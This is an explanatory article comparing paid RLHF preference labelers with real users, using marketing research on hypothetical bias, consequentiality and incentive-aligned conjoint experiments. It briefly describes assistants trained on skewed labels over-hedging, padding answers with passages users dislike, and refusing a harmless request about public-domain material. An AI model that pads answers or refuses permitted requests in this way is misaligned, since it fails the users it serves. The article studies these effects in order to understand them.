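# Hypothetical choice bias in AI preference annotation: do paid labelers choose as users would?

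## What labelers are asked to do, and why their choices are hypothetical

In preference annotation, paid workers called labelers (also annotators or raters) read a request to an AI model and two or more responses to it, then mark which response is better. Developers of AI assistants use these marks in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce more of what labelers marked as better. Users make requests for their own purposes and then send the email, run the code or follow the advice, whereas labelers move on to the next task after marking a response.

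Similarly, marketing researchers often ask people to choose among products they won't receive, and have found that these choices can wrongly predict what the same people buy and how much they pay. If labelers make the same error, assistants are learning from choices that users would not make. A labeler-user gap is any systematic difference between labelers' comparisons and users' preferences, and the lack of consequences is only one possible cause.

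### One comparison, from request to reward

Suppose someone asked a chatbot for a three-day plan for Lisbon with a small child. A developer takes the request from a log, has two models answer it, and sends the request and both answers to a company that employs labelers. Response A is an hour-by-hour schedule, and Response B is a short list with long breaks. A labeler who is not going to Lisbon reads the request and both responses, consults the guidelines, and perhaps looks up some opening hours. The labeler then marks A as slightly better and writes a sentence explaining why. The person who wanted the plan is not involved, and the labeler would earn the same pay for marking B.

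The developer then uses many such marks to train a reward model, which reads a request and a response and outputs one number, the reward. The usual link between rewards and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, named after the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r(A) and r(B) are the two rewards, the probability that a labeler prefers A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

With r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the exponential term is e^(−1), or about 0.37, and the probability that the labeler picks A is 1/1.37, or about 73%. Equal rewards give 50%. Training uses the labelers' choices to infer the rewards. Each comparison adds a penalty equal to the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeler's choice. In this example, the penalty is 0.31 if the labeler picked A and 1.31 if the labeler picked B. Reducing the total penalty over thousands of comparisons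 raises the rewards for responses that resemble the ones labelers picked. Further training then makes the assistant more likely to produce high-reward responses.

The probability depends only on the difference between the rewards. Rewards of 12 and 11 give the same 73%, so a comparison doesn't show whether either response was worth having. The formula also has no term for who chose or why, so the training data would record a labeler's guess about a stranger's holiday in the same way as the decision of a parent who has booked tickets.

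### Two labeling projects

The historical case is InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors through the freelancing site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. The team selected them partly on how well their rankings in a screening test agreed with the researchers' own. Of the 33,207 requests used to train the reward model, OpenAI's customers had typed 26,584 into a web page for trying out the models, and labelers wrote the other 6,623. For each request, a labeler saw four to nine responses, scored each from 1 to 7, ticked boxes for particular faults, and then ranked the whole set. Ranking nine responses yields 36 pairs. To save money, the team had only one labeler judge most comparisons.

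These labelers had to work out what a customer wanted from the text of the request alone, and they could skip a request whose purpose was very unclear. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that a labeler's reading of a request could differ from what the user meant, and that labelers could not see the setting in which a response would appear. Early in the project, labelers also marked whether an output was potentially harmful, but the researchers dropped that question because it took too much speculation about how anyone would use the output. They kept the question about helpfulness, which also depends on use. For borderline cases in the final evaluations, the instructions told labelers to ask "which output would you rather receive from a customer assistant", although they would not receive either one.

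*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), a more recent public dataset from the chip company NVIDIA, contains 40,476 comparisons from more than 6,400 labelers in 77 countries and regions. The requests came from WildChat-1M and ShareGPT, two collections of people's conversations with ChatGPT, the later of which ended in April 2024. The team chose the models that would write new responses in August 2024, at least some months after the users had asked their questions and received answers from ChatGPT. In longer conversations, the team also replaced the chatbot's earlier replies with text from other models, so labelers judged the last reply in a conversation the user had never had. However, a manual check of around a hundred such conversations suggested that unnatural ones were rare.

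Three to five labelers judged each pair on a scale from −3 (the first response is much better) to +3 (the second is much better). The scale had no zero, but labelers could reject both responses as invalid. For scientific requests they needed a relevant degree, and for programming requests experience as software engineers. The guidelines are long and specific:

- Overall helpfulness comes first in the ranking, then correctness, then clarity. Length and complexity matter only when the responses tie on everything else.
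- A labeler who considers two responses tied should slightly prefer the shorter one.
- Labelers may search the web but may not use AI tools.
- Written justifications should avoid first-person statements such as "I think that".
- Labelers skip requests for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice.

The ban on the first person makes the labeler more an assessor applying a standard than a customer with tastes. The last rule removes many of the requests for which a bad answer would harm a user most. After labeling, Wang and colleagues kept the three closest marks for each pair and discarded the pair if even those were more than two points apart. This filtering makes the data more consistent, but it cannot show that the original user would have agreed with the labelers.

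Commercial projects are harder to examine. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert calls the collection of this data one of the most opaque parts of the process and says a smaller contract costs about $500,000, with weekly deliveries over about six weeks. In one variant, which Anthropic used in its early work, the labeler talks with the model and chooses between two replies along the way. The labeler may have written the request, but usually because the job required one. Lambert notes that it is still an open question whether the same person should write the request and judge the responses, partly because people may favor a model that flatters them.

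### Conjoint analysis and hypothetical bias

Conjoint analysis is a marketing method that infers how much people value each feature of a product from their choices among described products. In the most common version, a restaurant that wants to price a dinner special would show a diner descriptions of several specials that differ in main dish, soup and price. The diner picks one or "none of these", then repeats this with new combinations. The analyst then finds the utilities that best fit the choices. A utility is a number for how much a feature adds to or subtracts from a special's appeal. The standard statistical tool is the logit model, which for a choice between two options is again the Bradley-Terry formula, with utilities in place of rewards.

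Many of these studies try to measure willingness to pay, which *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods* (Schmidt and Bijmolt, 2020) defines as the highest price a consumer would pay, the point at which buying and not buying are equally attractive. It can be calculated from the choices people make. Suppose a diner's answers give the dumpling special a utility of 3 before price and "none of these" a utility of 0.5. A price of $10 lowers the special's utility by 2, and a price of $12 lowers it by 3. The two options are equally attractive when the price lowers the special's utility by 2.5. Linear interpolation between the two prices puts the diner's willingness to pay at $11.

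Now suppose the same diner would pay at most $9 when the bill is real. The survey has then overstated willingness to pay by 22%. This is called hypothetical bias, the difference between what people choose when they face no consequences and what the same people choose when they do. Schmidt and Bijmolt pooled 77 studies of consumer goods and found an average overstatement of 21%. Most conjoint studies are open to this bias because participants usually don't have to consume anything they choose, as Ding, Grewal and Liechty (2005) point out in *Incentive-aligned conjoint analysis*. They tested a remedy called incentive alignment, in which participants might receive what they pick and have to pay for it.

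The bias varies by field. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues, 2021) reviews choice experiments across several branches of economics. It finds that health studies often show very little bias and studies of consumer goods and transport show a good deal, while results from environmental studies conflict.

### How far the comparison holds

On the surface, a labeler's task resembles a survey respondent's. Both repeatedly choose between options someone else has provided, without receiving the ones they choose, and an analyst infers from their choices what makes an option good.

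The largest difference between preference annotation and consumer research is price. Hypothetical bias in consumer research is mainly that people say they would pay more than they do pay, but a labeler has no price to weigh and no money to keep by declining both responses. Haghani and colleagues report that many studies find bias in total willingness to pay and in how often people choose to buy, but not in how people trade one feature against another, once the analysis allows for differences in how consistently people choose. Picking between two responses looks more like trading features than like deciding whether to buy. The 21% figure therefore does not carry over to labelers, and bias appears less regularly in the marketing results that most resemble preference annotation.

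The labeler also reads the full response, whereas the diner in the survey reads only a description of the dumplings. Reading is nearly all a user would do with a poem or a joke, but a user would start using the Lisbon plan only after reading it.

Preference annotation is also a job. Scale AI sets pay by project, expertise and local living costs, and Translated, the vendor for the multilingual part of HelpSteer3, has systems meant to ensure that labelers earn at least the local minimum wage. None of these terms depends on which response a labeler prefers. But Wang and colleagues credit the reliability of their data partly to quality control that filtered out underperforming labelers, so labelers do have a stake in meeting the client's standard. That stake gives them a reason to be careful and follow the guidelines, but no reason to imagine themselves in the user's situation.

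### Five sources of a labeler-user gap

If labelers and users turn out to prefer different responses, at least five things could be responsible.

1. Different people. Labelers may simply want other things than users do. Of the 19 InstructGPT labelers who answered a survey about themselves, about three quarters were under 35, and the largest national groups were Filipino and Bangladeshi. OpenAI's customers at the time came mostly from a waitlist that had started with the company's own employees.

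2. Someone else's request. The person who asked knows things that the request leaves out: the child naps at one o'clock, and the family has already seen the aquarium. A labeler with identical tastes would still lack this knowledge.

3. No consequences. The labeler does not have to use the chosen response, and may take less care over it or give more weight to what looks impressive. Some labelers may believe that their marks will shape a model they care about (economists call such a belief consequentiality), but that is a fainter stake than having to follow the plan.

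4. Payment and instructions. Labelers apply a client's rules, which can pull their marks away from their own taste and from the user's. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that InstructGPT hedged too much partly because they had told labelers to reward epistemic humility, meaning openness about uncertainty. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's labelers marked strong preferences more often than Translated's did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vendors may have trained their labelers differently, though easier requests in the multilingual part could also explain it.

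5. Judging before the result is known. The hour-by-hour plan may look better until the family finds the museum closed on Monday. A user who chooses in earnest can make this mistake too, just as a paying diner orders before tasting the food.

Only the absence of consequences produces hypothetical bias in the strict sense, because the definition compares the choices the same person makes with and without having to live with them. Haghani and colleagues treat hypothetical bias as one component of external validity, the degree to which a study's results hold outside the study. The other four sources also limit external validity, but each would need a different fix. For example, giving labelers a stake in the outcome would not tell them when the child naps, and recruiting labelers who resemble users would still leave their choices without consequences.

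A clean test would have the same person choose twice for the same request, under the same instructions, once with nothing at stake and once knowing that they must use the response they pick. Ordinary labeling data cannot provide this test because the person who faces the consequences is usually the person whose request it is. Nobody can make a labeler use a travel plan, for example, if the labeler has no trip to take. A bonus for matching the user's choice would give the labeler a stake in guessing correctly, but not a need for the plan. When a study compares paid labelers with people in the middle of their own tasks, all five sources may affect the result at once, possibly in opposite directions. A large gap in such a study would therefore not be evidence of hypothetical bias in particular, and a small gap would not rule it out.

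## When missing consequences would change a comparison

A labeler with nothing at stake could like every response more than a user would, choose less carefully, or care about different things. These differences affect the reward model in different ways, and only the last can make labelers as a group favor the response that users would reject.

### Constants, scale and weights

Suppose that whoever chooses gives each feature of a response a weight, multiplies the feature by its weight, and adds up the products to get the response's value, V. The Bradley-Terry formula then becomes

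P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−s × (V(A) − V(B))))

The weights determine which response has the higher value. The choice scale, s, measures how consistently choices follow the weights. At s = 0 the chooser picks at random, and at a very high s they almost always pick the response with the higher value.

This example uses invented numbers to compare two answers to the same question. Response A is concise, scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for apparent thoroughness, and takes 1 minute to read. Response B is long, scores 0.8 for accuracy and 1 for apparent thoroughness, and takes 3 minutes. A user gives weights of 1 to accuracy, 0.3 to apparent thoroughness and −0.5 to each minute of reading. This user values A at 1 + 0 − 0.5 = 0.5 and B at 0.8 + 0.3 − 1.5 = −0.4. At a scale of 1, the difference of 0.9 means the user has a 71% chance of choosing A. The table compares this user with three imaginary labelers.

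| Chooser | Weights (accuracy, thoroughness, minutes) | Scale | Value of A | Value of B | Chance of choosing A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User | 1, 0.3, −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 71% |
| Labeler who likes everything more | The same, plus 2 for any response | 1 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 71% |
| Labeler who takes less care | 1, 0.3, −0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 61% |
| Labeler who cares about different things | 0.6, 0.6, −0.1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.78 | 43% |

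As with the rewards of 12 and 11, the extra 2 points cancel. They would matter only if the chooser could decline both responses. If "neither" has a value of 0, then under the same kind of model the user declines 30% of the time and the generous labeler 6%, but both choose A in 71% of the remaining cases. Similarly, if a shopper overstates willingness to pay for everything, the resulting forecast has too many sales but ranks the products correctly. Inflated willingness to pay therefore does not by itself imply that labelers rank responses wrongly.

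The less careful labeler still favors A, but picks B 39% of the time instead of 29%. A labeler who chose like the user on half of all comparisons and at random on the rest would produce almost the same result. Distinguishing a 61% preference from random choice takes about four times as many marks as distinguishing a 71% preference. Each mark is also less reliable, which matters in a project like InstructGPT, where only one labeler judged most comparisons. With enough similar comparisons, though, the reward model would still learn that A is better.

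More data from the labeler in the last row only makes the wrong order more certain. Reversing this pair takes more than one change. A labeler who differed from the user only in the weight on reading time would still choose A 52% of the time, and one who differed only in the weight on thoroughness would choose it 65% of the time. But wrong weights can do harm even if labelers put every pair in the right order, because further training pushes the assistant toward new responses that score well. Suppose an extra passage adds 0.5 to apparent thoroughness and a minute to the reading time. The passage is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 by the labeler's weights and 0.15 − 0.5 = −0.35 by the user's. An assistant that learned the labeler's weights would keep adding passages that the user would rather not read.

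### Which weights would shift

Economists have measured how weights change when choices have no consequences. Carson and Groves (2010), in *Incentive and Information Properties of Preference Questions*, explain that a choice model can estimate weights only in combination with scale, which reflects how consistently people choose. If all of one group's estimates are half the size of another's, the groups have the same tastes and differ only in consistency. If only some of the estimates are smaller, their tastes differ.

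An experiment on tree planting contains an example of each. In *Truth in Consequentiality*, Vossler, Doyon and Rondeau (2012) had 220 people in Quebec City vote yes or no on 12 proposals to plant rows of trees on farmland. The plantings varied in length, number of rows, location and cost to the voter (C$10 to C$75). In three of the four groups, the votes could lead to a real planting that every participant had to help pay for, and three plantings went ahead. In the fourth group nobody paid, although the researchers told everyone that policymakers would see the results.

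The unpaid voters appeared willing to pay more than the paid voters with the clearest voting rule. Dividing the published estimates by the spread of the random part of the choices makes them comparable with the weights in the table above. After this adjustment, the unpaid voters' weights for length, number of rows and location were within 8% of the clear-rule group's, but their weight for cost was 35% smaller. Another paid group had a harder rule to follow, in which each vote added a poker chip to a bag and a single draw decided the outcome. All four of that group's weights were 42% to 48% smaller than the clear-rule group's, which is roughly what a lower choice scale would produce. These figures are rough because each group had only about 55 people, but the pattern makes sense, since the unpaid voters gave less weight to the one feature that would have cost them money if the choice had been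 real.

By analogy, a labeler might give less weight to what a person notices only when using a response, such as mistakes that surface later, advice that is hard to carry out, or a poor fit with the user's circumstances. Apparent thoroughness, tone and formatting are visible on the page, so they would matter relatively more.

Reading time is a harder case because labelers spend it too. Someone who reads pair after pair may come to dislike long responses more than a user who asked one question. But a labeler who has already read both responses saves no time by choosing the shorter one. Labelers may also care more about accuracy than users do, since guidelines like HelpSteer3's emphasize it and a web search can expose a false claim that a hurried user would accept. The direction of any shift is therefore uncertain. If users like long responses, a labeler who favors them is not making a mistake.

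### Consequentiality

Richard Carson and Theodore Groves consider "hypothetical" a poor label for surveys, because many survey answers do have consequences. They prefer to ask whether a question is consequential. With Mark Machina, they set out two conditions for this in a paper in the Environmental Law Institute's *Stated Preference* (2000), the proceedings of a workshop for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Respondents must believe that their answers may influence a decision, and they must care how that decision turns out. A non-smoker, for example, may not care whether a company launches a new cigarette. If either condition fails, every answer serves the respondent equally well, and economic theory doesn't predict whether they will answer honestly.

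If both conditions hold, honesty can be the best strategy. In the simplest case, people vote yes or no on one project, each yes vote makes the project more likely, and everyone must pay if it goes ahead. Vossler and colleagues give a short proof. A dishonest vote changes the voter's expected benefit by

(change in the project's probability) × (value with the project − value without it)

A voter who wants the project and votes no makes the first term negative and leaves the second positive. A voter who doesn't want it and votes yes does the reverse. The product is never positive, so nobody gains by lying, however the others vote.

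Other surveys reward dishonesty. According to Carson and Groves, people who might want a new product have a reason to exaggerate their interest, because this makes a launch more likely and they can decide later whether to buy. If the product is already on sale, the same people have a reason to seem more sensitive to price than they are, in the hope that the price will fall. On their account, the direction of the error depends on what respondents think the survey is for.

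Labelers meet the first condition better than most survey respondents, because developers pay for their labels to change a model. But they often fail the second, because few will rely on that model for the kind of request they are judging. A labeler who isn't going to Lisbon is in much the same position as the non-smoker.

Some labelers do care how the model turns out, such as a programmer who labels responses for a coding assistant and also uses it at work. Even for them, honesty may not be the best strategy. For a series of votes, the proof by Vossler and colleagues requires each vote to affect only one possible outcome, but all of a project's marks train the same reward model. A programmer who hates long explanations could push the assistant towards brevity by always marking the shorter response as better, even when the longer one was more useful. This possibility is only theoretical,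 and a single labeler among thousands would have little influence.

The tree-planting experiment also suggests that believing in one's influence can partly replace payment. After voting, participants rated how much they thought the authorities would take their choices into account. Of the 55 unpaid voters, 30 answered "moderately" or more strongly, and the researchers could not detect a difference in willingness to pay between these 30 and the paid groups. However, with only 30 people, the test could have missed a real difference, and those who believed in their influence may have differed from the rest in other ways. Participants were also voting on plantings in their own province, whereas telling labelers that their marks matter would make them more confident of their influence but would not give them a use for the response.

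### What labelers' pay rewards

Labelers' clearest stake is their pay. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models a labeler who considers only pay and effort, not their own liking for a response or the quality of the finished assistant. The labeler judges some share of the comparisons carefully and chooses at random on the rest. The company cannot see that share and has to estimate it, either by comparing the labeler's choices with an expert's or by presenting some pairs twice and counting how often the two choices match.

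Comparing marks with an expert's works badly for close pairs. If h is the share of careful judgments, p the probability that a careful labeler picks A, and q the probability that the expert does, then

P(labeler and expert agree) = 1/2 + 2h(p − 1/2)(q − 1/2)

Suppose the labeler and the expert both have the tastes of the user in the table, so p and q are 71%. A labeler who is always careful then agrees with the expert 59% of the time, compared with 50% for one who always tosses a coin. On three of the four datasets that Liu, Wang and colleagues examined, a company would need to check 100 to 500 marks per labeler to tell careful from careless work with reasonable confidence, even under ideal conditions.

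The problem is worse if the expert does not share users' tastes. Suppose the expert has the weights in the last row of the table and picks A 43% of the time. A careful labeler who chooses exactly as users do then agrees with the expert only 47% of the time, less often than the coin-tosser. Paying for agreement would give this labeler a reason to stop choosing as users do. Checking whether labelers make the same choice when shown the same pair twice avoids relying on the expert's tastes. But a labeler who always marks the longer response would pass this check without considering which response is better.

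A company can use either check to award a bonus for reaching a set mark or to raise pay with each match. A bonus gives labelers a reason to do just enough to pass. More checks make the test more precise, but they also let labelers aim closer to the pass mark. In the model, the company loses money because it can't see labelers' effort. Once the number of checks is large, quadrupling it cuts that loss to about a quarter if pay rises with each match, but only to a little under half with a bonus.

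Another common check uses golden questions, which are comparisons with known answers that the company mixes in with the ordinary ones. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, argue that the answers must be nearly certain, because a careful labeler could miss a close one because of taste. The questions must also look like the others, or labelers will work hard only on those. In one version of the model, effort is the choice scale, which runs from 0 (a coin toss) to 1 (full commitment), and the underlying rewards are the same for everyone. More effort could raise the careless labeler's 61% in the table to 71%, but the model doesn't cover labelers with different weights.

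The team tested golden questions on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online studies. They asked each person to pick the safer response in nine pairs, most of which answered requests that invited harmful or illegal advice. Two of the nine were golden questions, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. For half the participants, the golden questions stated which response to select.

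With disguised golden questions, participants who got both right chose the reference answer on 92.2% of the other pairs, compared with 81.1% for those who missed at least one. With openly marked questions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. The disguised questions separated careful from careless participants somewhat better, but the groups were small. Everyone had a chance at the bonus, so the results cannot show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

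The reference answers were labels already in the dataset, and the researchers kept only pairs on which a reward model strongly favored the existing label. They also used a reward model to choose the golden questions. Reward models are trained on earlier comparisons, so if earlier labelers overvalued thoroughness, golden questions chosen this way could reward new labelers for doing the same. At best, such checks reward effort and agreement with a reference rather than reporting one's own preference, which may still differ from the user's.

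### When a gap is an error

What the developer wants from labelers determines whether they should choose as users would. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles for labelers: extension, evidence and authority. In the extension role, labelers judge as the developer would, on cases the developer has no time to judge. In the evidence role, they give the developer new information about facts or people's preferences. In the authority role, a representative group of labelers decides on the public's behalf how the model should behave, and the developer has reason to comply even if it disagrees.

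One pair from the golden-question experiment shows how a labeler's choice can differ from a user's. The user asked for ways to avoid paying for copyrighted material. One response said there was no legal way, and the other listed several options, including public-domain material. The labelers' instruction to pick the safer response favors the refusal, while the user would probably have wanted the list.

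- **Extension:** If the developer has a rule against such advice, a labeler who marks the refusal as better is doing the job correctly. The labeler-user gap is intended.
- **Evidence about facts:** The question is whether the listed options are legal, and users' wishes have no bearing on it. Public-domain material is free to use, so a labeler who took the refusal to be accurate would be wrong, but not because users disliked it.
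- **Evidence about preferences:** If the developer wants to know what users prefer, marking the refusal as better is an error. If it wants to know what the wider community finds acceptable, users' wishes are only part of the answer.
- **Authority:** A representative public may decide to withhold something that users want. A gap would then be legitimate, but a few dozen contractors chosen for agreeing with the developer could not claim this role.

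Treating labelers as an extension of the developer does not justify every gap between their choices and users' choices, because the developer may want them to pick what users would find helpful. Coyne notes that labelers should then follow users' preferences rather than the developer's own taste. A labeler who rewards padding that users dislike is making a mistake by the developer's standard too.

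Real projects often mix the roles. Coyne classes InstructGPT as extension because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences. Yet they asked for "helpful, truthful, and harmless" outputs without telling labelers whose standard to apply, so one labeler might follow company policy and another a personal view. In early work at Anthropic, by contrast, labelers interpreted "helpful" and "harmless" for themselves, and the company did not filter them by agreement. Coyne counts this work as evidence, although the researchers discussed hard cases with the labelers, which made the judgments less independent.

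Coyne recommends separate labeling processes for different qualities. Reference answers and agreement between labelers are reasonable checks when labelers stand in for the developer, and agreement can also help when they judge facts. Neither is suitable for learning what a population prefers, because disagreement is part of the finding. For the same reason, developers should record the share of labelers who chose each response, not just the majority's choice. If 60% of users would choose A and 40% would choose B, recording only "A is better" discards the preference of the 40%.

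Researchers comparing labelers with users therefore have to separate safety from helpfulness, or they will mistake the effect of a safety rule for a difference in preferences.

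## Consumer experiments that made choices real

Consumer experiments can isolate the effect of missing consequences better than comparisons of labelers with users. Researchers can ask similar people the same questions about the same products and vary only whether their choices are binding.

### Dinner specials and snacks

Ding and colleagues ran their first experiment in a Chinese restaurant at dinnertime. Participants chose repeatedly among dinner specials, as in ordinary conjoint analysis. In one group, nothing followed from the choices. In the other, the researchers drew one of each participant's choices at random and carried it out, so the participant got that special and paid for it. Since any choice might count, it made sense to treat every one as an order. A participant who made n choices and picked a worse option in one of them lowered their expected benefit by

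(value of the best option − value of the option picked) / n

and had nothing to gain in return.

*Crossing incentive alignment and adaptive designs in choice-based conjoint* (Sablotny-Wackershauser, Lichters and colleagues, 2024) tested how well participants' earlier answers predicted a later real choice from a menu of 20 specials, with the option to decline them all. The predicted favorite matched the real choice for 48% of participants whose earlier choices could become real and 26% of those whose earlier choices could not. A random guess would be right about 5% of the time.

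The second experiment used snacks, with 30 combinations in the final choice. The hit rates were only 18% for the real-choice group and 13% for the hypothetical group, a difference of one or two people with about 30 in each group. By a looser measure, the real choice was among the two predicted favorites for 36% of the first group and 16% of the second, a difference of about six people. The restaurant groups had about 27 people each. Real choices gave better predictions in both experiments, but neither experiment was large enough to show how much better.

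The estimated weights also changed, above all the weight on price. Participants who might have to pay were more sensitive to price. A change in this weight can reverse a choice as well as inflate willingness to pay. Suppose a duck special is worth 8 points before price and costs $14, while a dumpling special is worth 6 points and costs $10. If each dollar subtracts 0.6 points, the duck scores −0.4 and the dumplings 0, so the diner prefers the dumplings. If each dollar subtracts 0.4 points, the duck wins by 2.4 to 2. Better predictions in the restaurant could therefore come from a more accurate price weight alone, even if hypothetical diners had reported their food preferences perfectly.

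### Mechanisms that need fewer real products

To carry out a randomly drawn choice, researchers must be able to supply every option they show. A restaurant can do this, but an electronics company can't build thousands of different music players for a survey. In a later pizza experiment by Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues, the kitchen could make any of the 20,736 menus formed by combining pizza types, sizes, sauces, toppings, cheeses, spices and drinks.

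Ding (2007), in *An Incentive-Aligned Mechanism for Conjoint Analysis*, proposed a method that needs only one real product. It borrows a lottery that the researchers Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak devised in 1964:

1. The participant answers ordinary conjoint questions about many imaginary versions of the product.
2. The researchers estimate the participant's weights and use them to calculate willingness to pay for the one version they have.
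3. They draw a price at random.
4. If the calculated willingness to pay is at least as high as the price, the participant buys the product at that price. Otherwise there is no sale.

Suppose a music player is worth $80 to someone. If their answers imply $80, they buy it at a price of $70 and are $10 better off, but they don't buy it at $90. If they exaggerate and their answers imply $100, they must buy it at $90 and pay $10 more than it is worth to them. If they understate their interest and their answers imply $60, they miss the bargain at $70. Their answers determine whether they buy but don't affect the price, so answering falsely can't lower it.

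Ding proved that truthful answers form a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, meaning that a participant who expects everyone else to answer truthfully can't expect to do better by answering differently. With real iPods as prizes, Ding's method predicted purchases substantially better than standard conjoint analysis.

The proof assumes that participants trust the calculation. Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues point out that estimated weights are imprecise and that estimating them takes time. Participants may not see how their answers determine the reward, which could weaken their motive to answer carefully. Carrying out a past choice avoids this problem because anyone can see how the choice led to the reward.

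Songting Dong, Min Ding and Joel Huber removed the need to calculate a price in *A simple mechanism to incentive-align conjoint experiments* (2010). The researchers use each participant's conjoint answers to estimate how much the participant values each product feature. They use these estimates to rank a hidden list of at least two real products, and award the top one. Because participants don't know what is on the list, they can't aim for a particular prize, and their best approach is to answer according to their real preferences. A participant who pretends to love sea views may win a weekend at the coast instead of the mountain hotel they would have preferred. This mechanism suits comparisons between responses better than a price lottery does, because it rewards answers that produce the right ranking and doesn't require putting a money value on anything.

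Researchers can also attach stakes to a ranking that participants make themselves. In an experiment on food processors, Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues asked people to rank six products and gave higher-ranked products a better chance of becoming the prize. With J products, the one at rank r had a probability of

(J + 1 − r) / (1 + 2 + ... + J)

For six products the denominator is 21, so the first-ranked product had a 6/21 chance (28.6%), the second 5/21 (23.8%), and the last 1/21 (4.8%). Ranking a worse product above a better one would shift probability from the better one to the worse one.

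### What later experiments added

Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues collected 18 comparisons of hypothetical and incentive-aligned conjoint analysis. The table gives the hit rates for eight of them.

| Product | What could become real | Options in the final choice | Hypothetical | Incentive-aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dinner special | A past choice | 20 or none | 26% | 48% |
| Snack combination | A past choice | 30 or none | 13% | 18% |
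| iPod shuffle | A purchase at a random price | 16 or none | 21% | 34% |
| iPod nano | A purchase at a random price | 16 or none | 17% | 36% |
| Weekend trip | The top product on a hidden list | 9 | 24% | 41% |
| Camcorder | A past choice | 10 | 29% | 35% |
| Smartwatch | A past choice | 12 or none | 24% | 33% |
| Music streaming | A purchase at a random price | 3 or none | 49% | 59% |

The hit rate was lower with stakes in only one of the 18 comparisons, a movie-streaming test where it was already 90% without them and 89% with them. However, most groups had between 20 and 60 people, and Min Ding was an author of the research behind seven of the comparisons. The two largest comparisons, which averaged 263 people per group for smartwatches and 478 for music streaming, found gains of 9 and 10 percentage points. These are a better guide than the 22-point gain in the restaurant experiment. The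 gains may also fade. When the final choice was repeated two weeks later in the camcorder experiment, the hit rate was 32% in both groups.

In the music-streaming experiment, the researchers told participants about a possible purchase but never carried it out. Predictions still improved, so the improvement came from participants' belief that their answers might have consequences. The smartwatch experiment, by Hauser and colleagues (2019), also varied the realism of the pictures. In a reanalysis of its data, Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues found that realistic pictures and real stakes each improved predictions over a hypothetical survey in plain text, but that using both was no better than using one. Real stakes may therefore help partly by making people examine a product that a bare description leaves vague, whereas labelers already have the full response in front of them.

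Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues then tested whether stakes still help when the questions are better. In their adaptive survey, participants first put together their ideal product, with a price for each feature. They then see variations on that product and say which ones they would consider, and which features are essential or unacceptable. Next, they choose among the acceptable variations in a knockout tournament. Finally, they say how likely they would be to buy some of the products. A standard survey instead uses a fixed series of choices, many of which may contain nothing the participant wants.

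In the food-processor experiment, 422 people took either the standard or the adaptive survey, with or without stakes. Everyone also made several more choices that could become real. Participants had a 1-in-30 chance of winning a food processor and the remainder of €400 after subtracting its price.

| Survey | Average hit rate | Match between predicted and actual rankings | Typical highest price |
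|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, hypothetical | 22.5% | 0.29 | €370 |
| Standard, incentive-aligned | 32.4% | 0.31 | €357 |
| Adaptive, hypothetical | 37.6% | 0.42 | €193 |
| Adaptive, incentive-aligned | 45.7% | 0.41 | €169 |

The hit rates are averages over three choices. The match between rankings is a correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column is the highest price a typical participant would pay, averaged over all versions of the product the survey could describe.

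Stakes raised the hit rate by 8 to 10 points, although the expected loss from a careless answer was tiny. In the standard survey, a choice became real only if the participant won (a 1 in 30 chance), a coin toss selected the survey over the later choices, and a draw then picked that choice out of 14. The combined chance was 1 in 840, so someone who picked a processor worth €40 less to them than the best option lost less than 5 cents on average.

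Adaptive questions had a larger effect than stakes on every measure in the table. The difference is largest for price. Adding stakes to the standard survey lowered the typical highest price by about 4%, while switching to adaptive questions without stakes roughly halved it. An incentive-aligned survey can still misjudge what people would pay if its questions are poor. Adaptive questions also reduced the estimated appeal of unusual features, such as garlic on a pizza, and of extras that have little to do with using the product, such as a recipe book.

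Stakes hardly helped with the rankings, which are closer to a labeler's work than the purchases are. The correlation rose by 0.02 in the standard survey and fell by 0.01 in the adaptive one. With stakes, participants also ranked the product predicted to be their favorite slightly higher, but this improvement was barely statistically significant.

Across their four experiments, Sablotny-Wackershauser and colleagues found that participants with something at stake spent about 5% longer on each task. Stakes had no statistically significant effect on choice scale, which reflects how consistently people choose, though the result was close enough to the usual threshold that a modest effect is possible. Adaptive questions, which offered more relevant options, raised choice scale by about 50%.

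### How much people overstate what they would pay

The 21% average overstatement that Schmidt and Bijmolt found comes from 115 comparisons of hypothetical with real willingness to pay. Researchers asked people directly about prices in 85 of them and used indirect methods, chiefly conjoint analysis, in the other 30. Conjoint analysis was less accurate than direct questions, though many marketing researchers had expected the opposite because choosing among products resembles shopping. For everyday goods under typical conditions, the meta-analysis predicts an overstatement of 9% for direct questions and 19% for indirect methods. For specialty goods, which take a lot of effort to find and compare, the figures are 28% and 40%.

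Schmidt and Bijmolt offer two possible explanations. People who make many choices in a row may stick to the pattern set by their first answers, even if those answers were partly arbitrary. They may also compare options with each other and give less attention to the price itself. If so, conjoint analysis could rank products well and still misestimate what people would pay for each of them.

Several other factors affected the size of the bias:

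- It was smaller in samples made up only of students, where the predicted error for direct questions was a 2% understatement.
- It may grow with the value of the product, by about 2% for each additional $100, but the evidence for this is weak.
- Letting people try the product first, paying them to take part, or giving them money to spend made no detectable difference.
- It was larger when researchers had participants practice with mock auctions before measuring what they would really pay. In the conjoint example above, practice raises the predicted overstatement from 19% to 46%.

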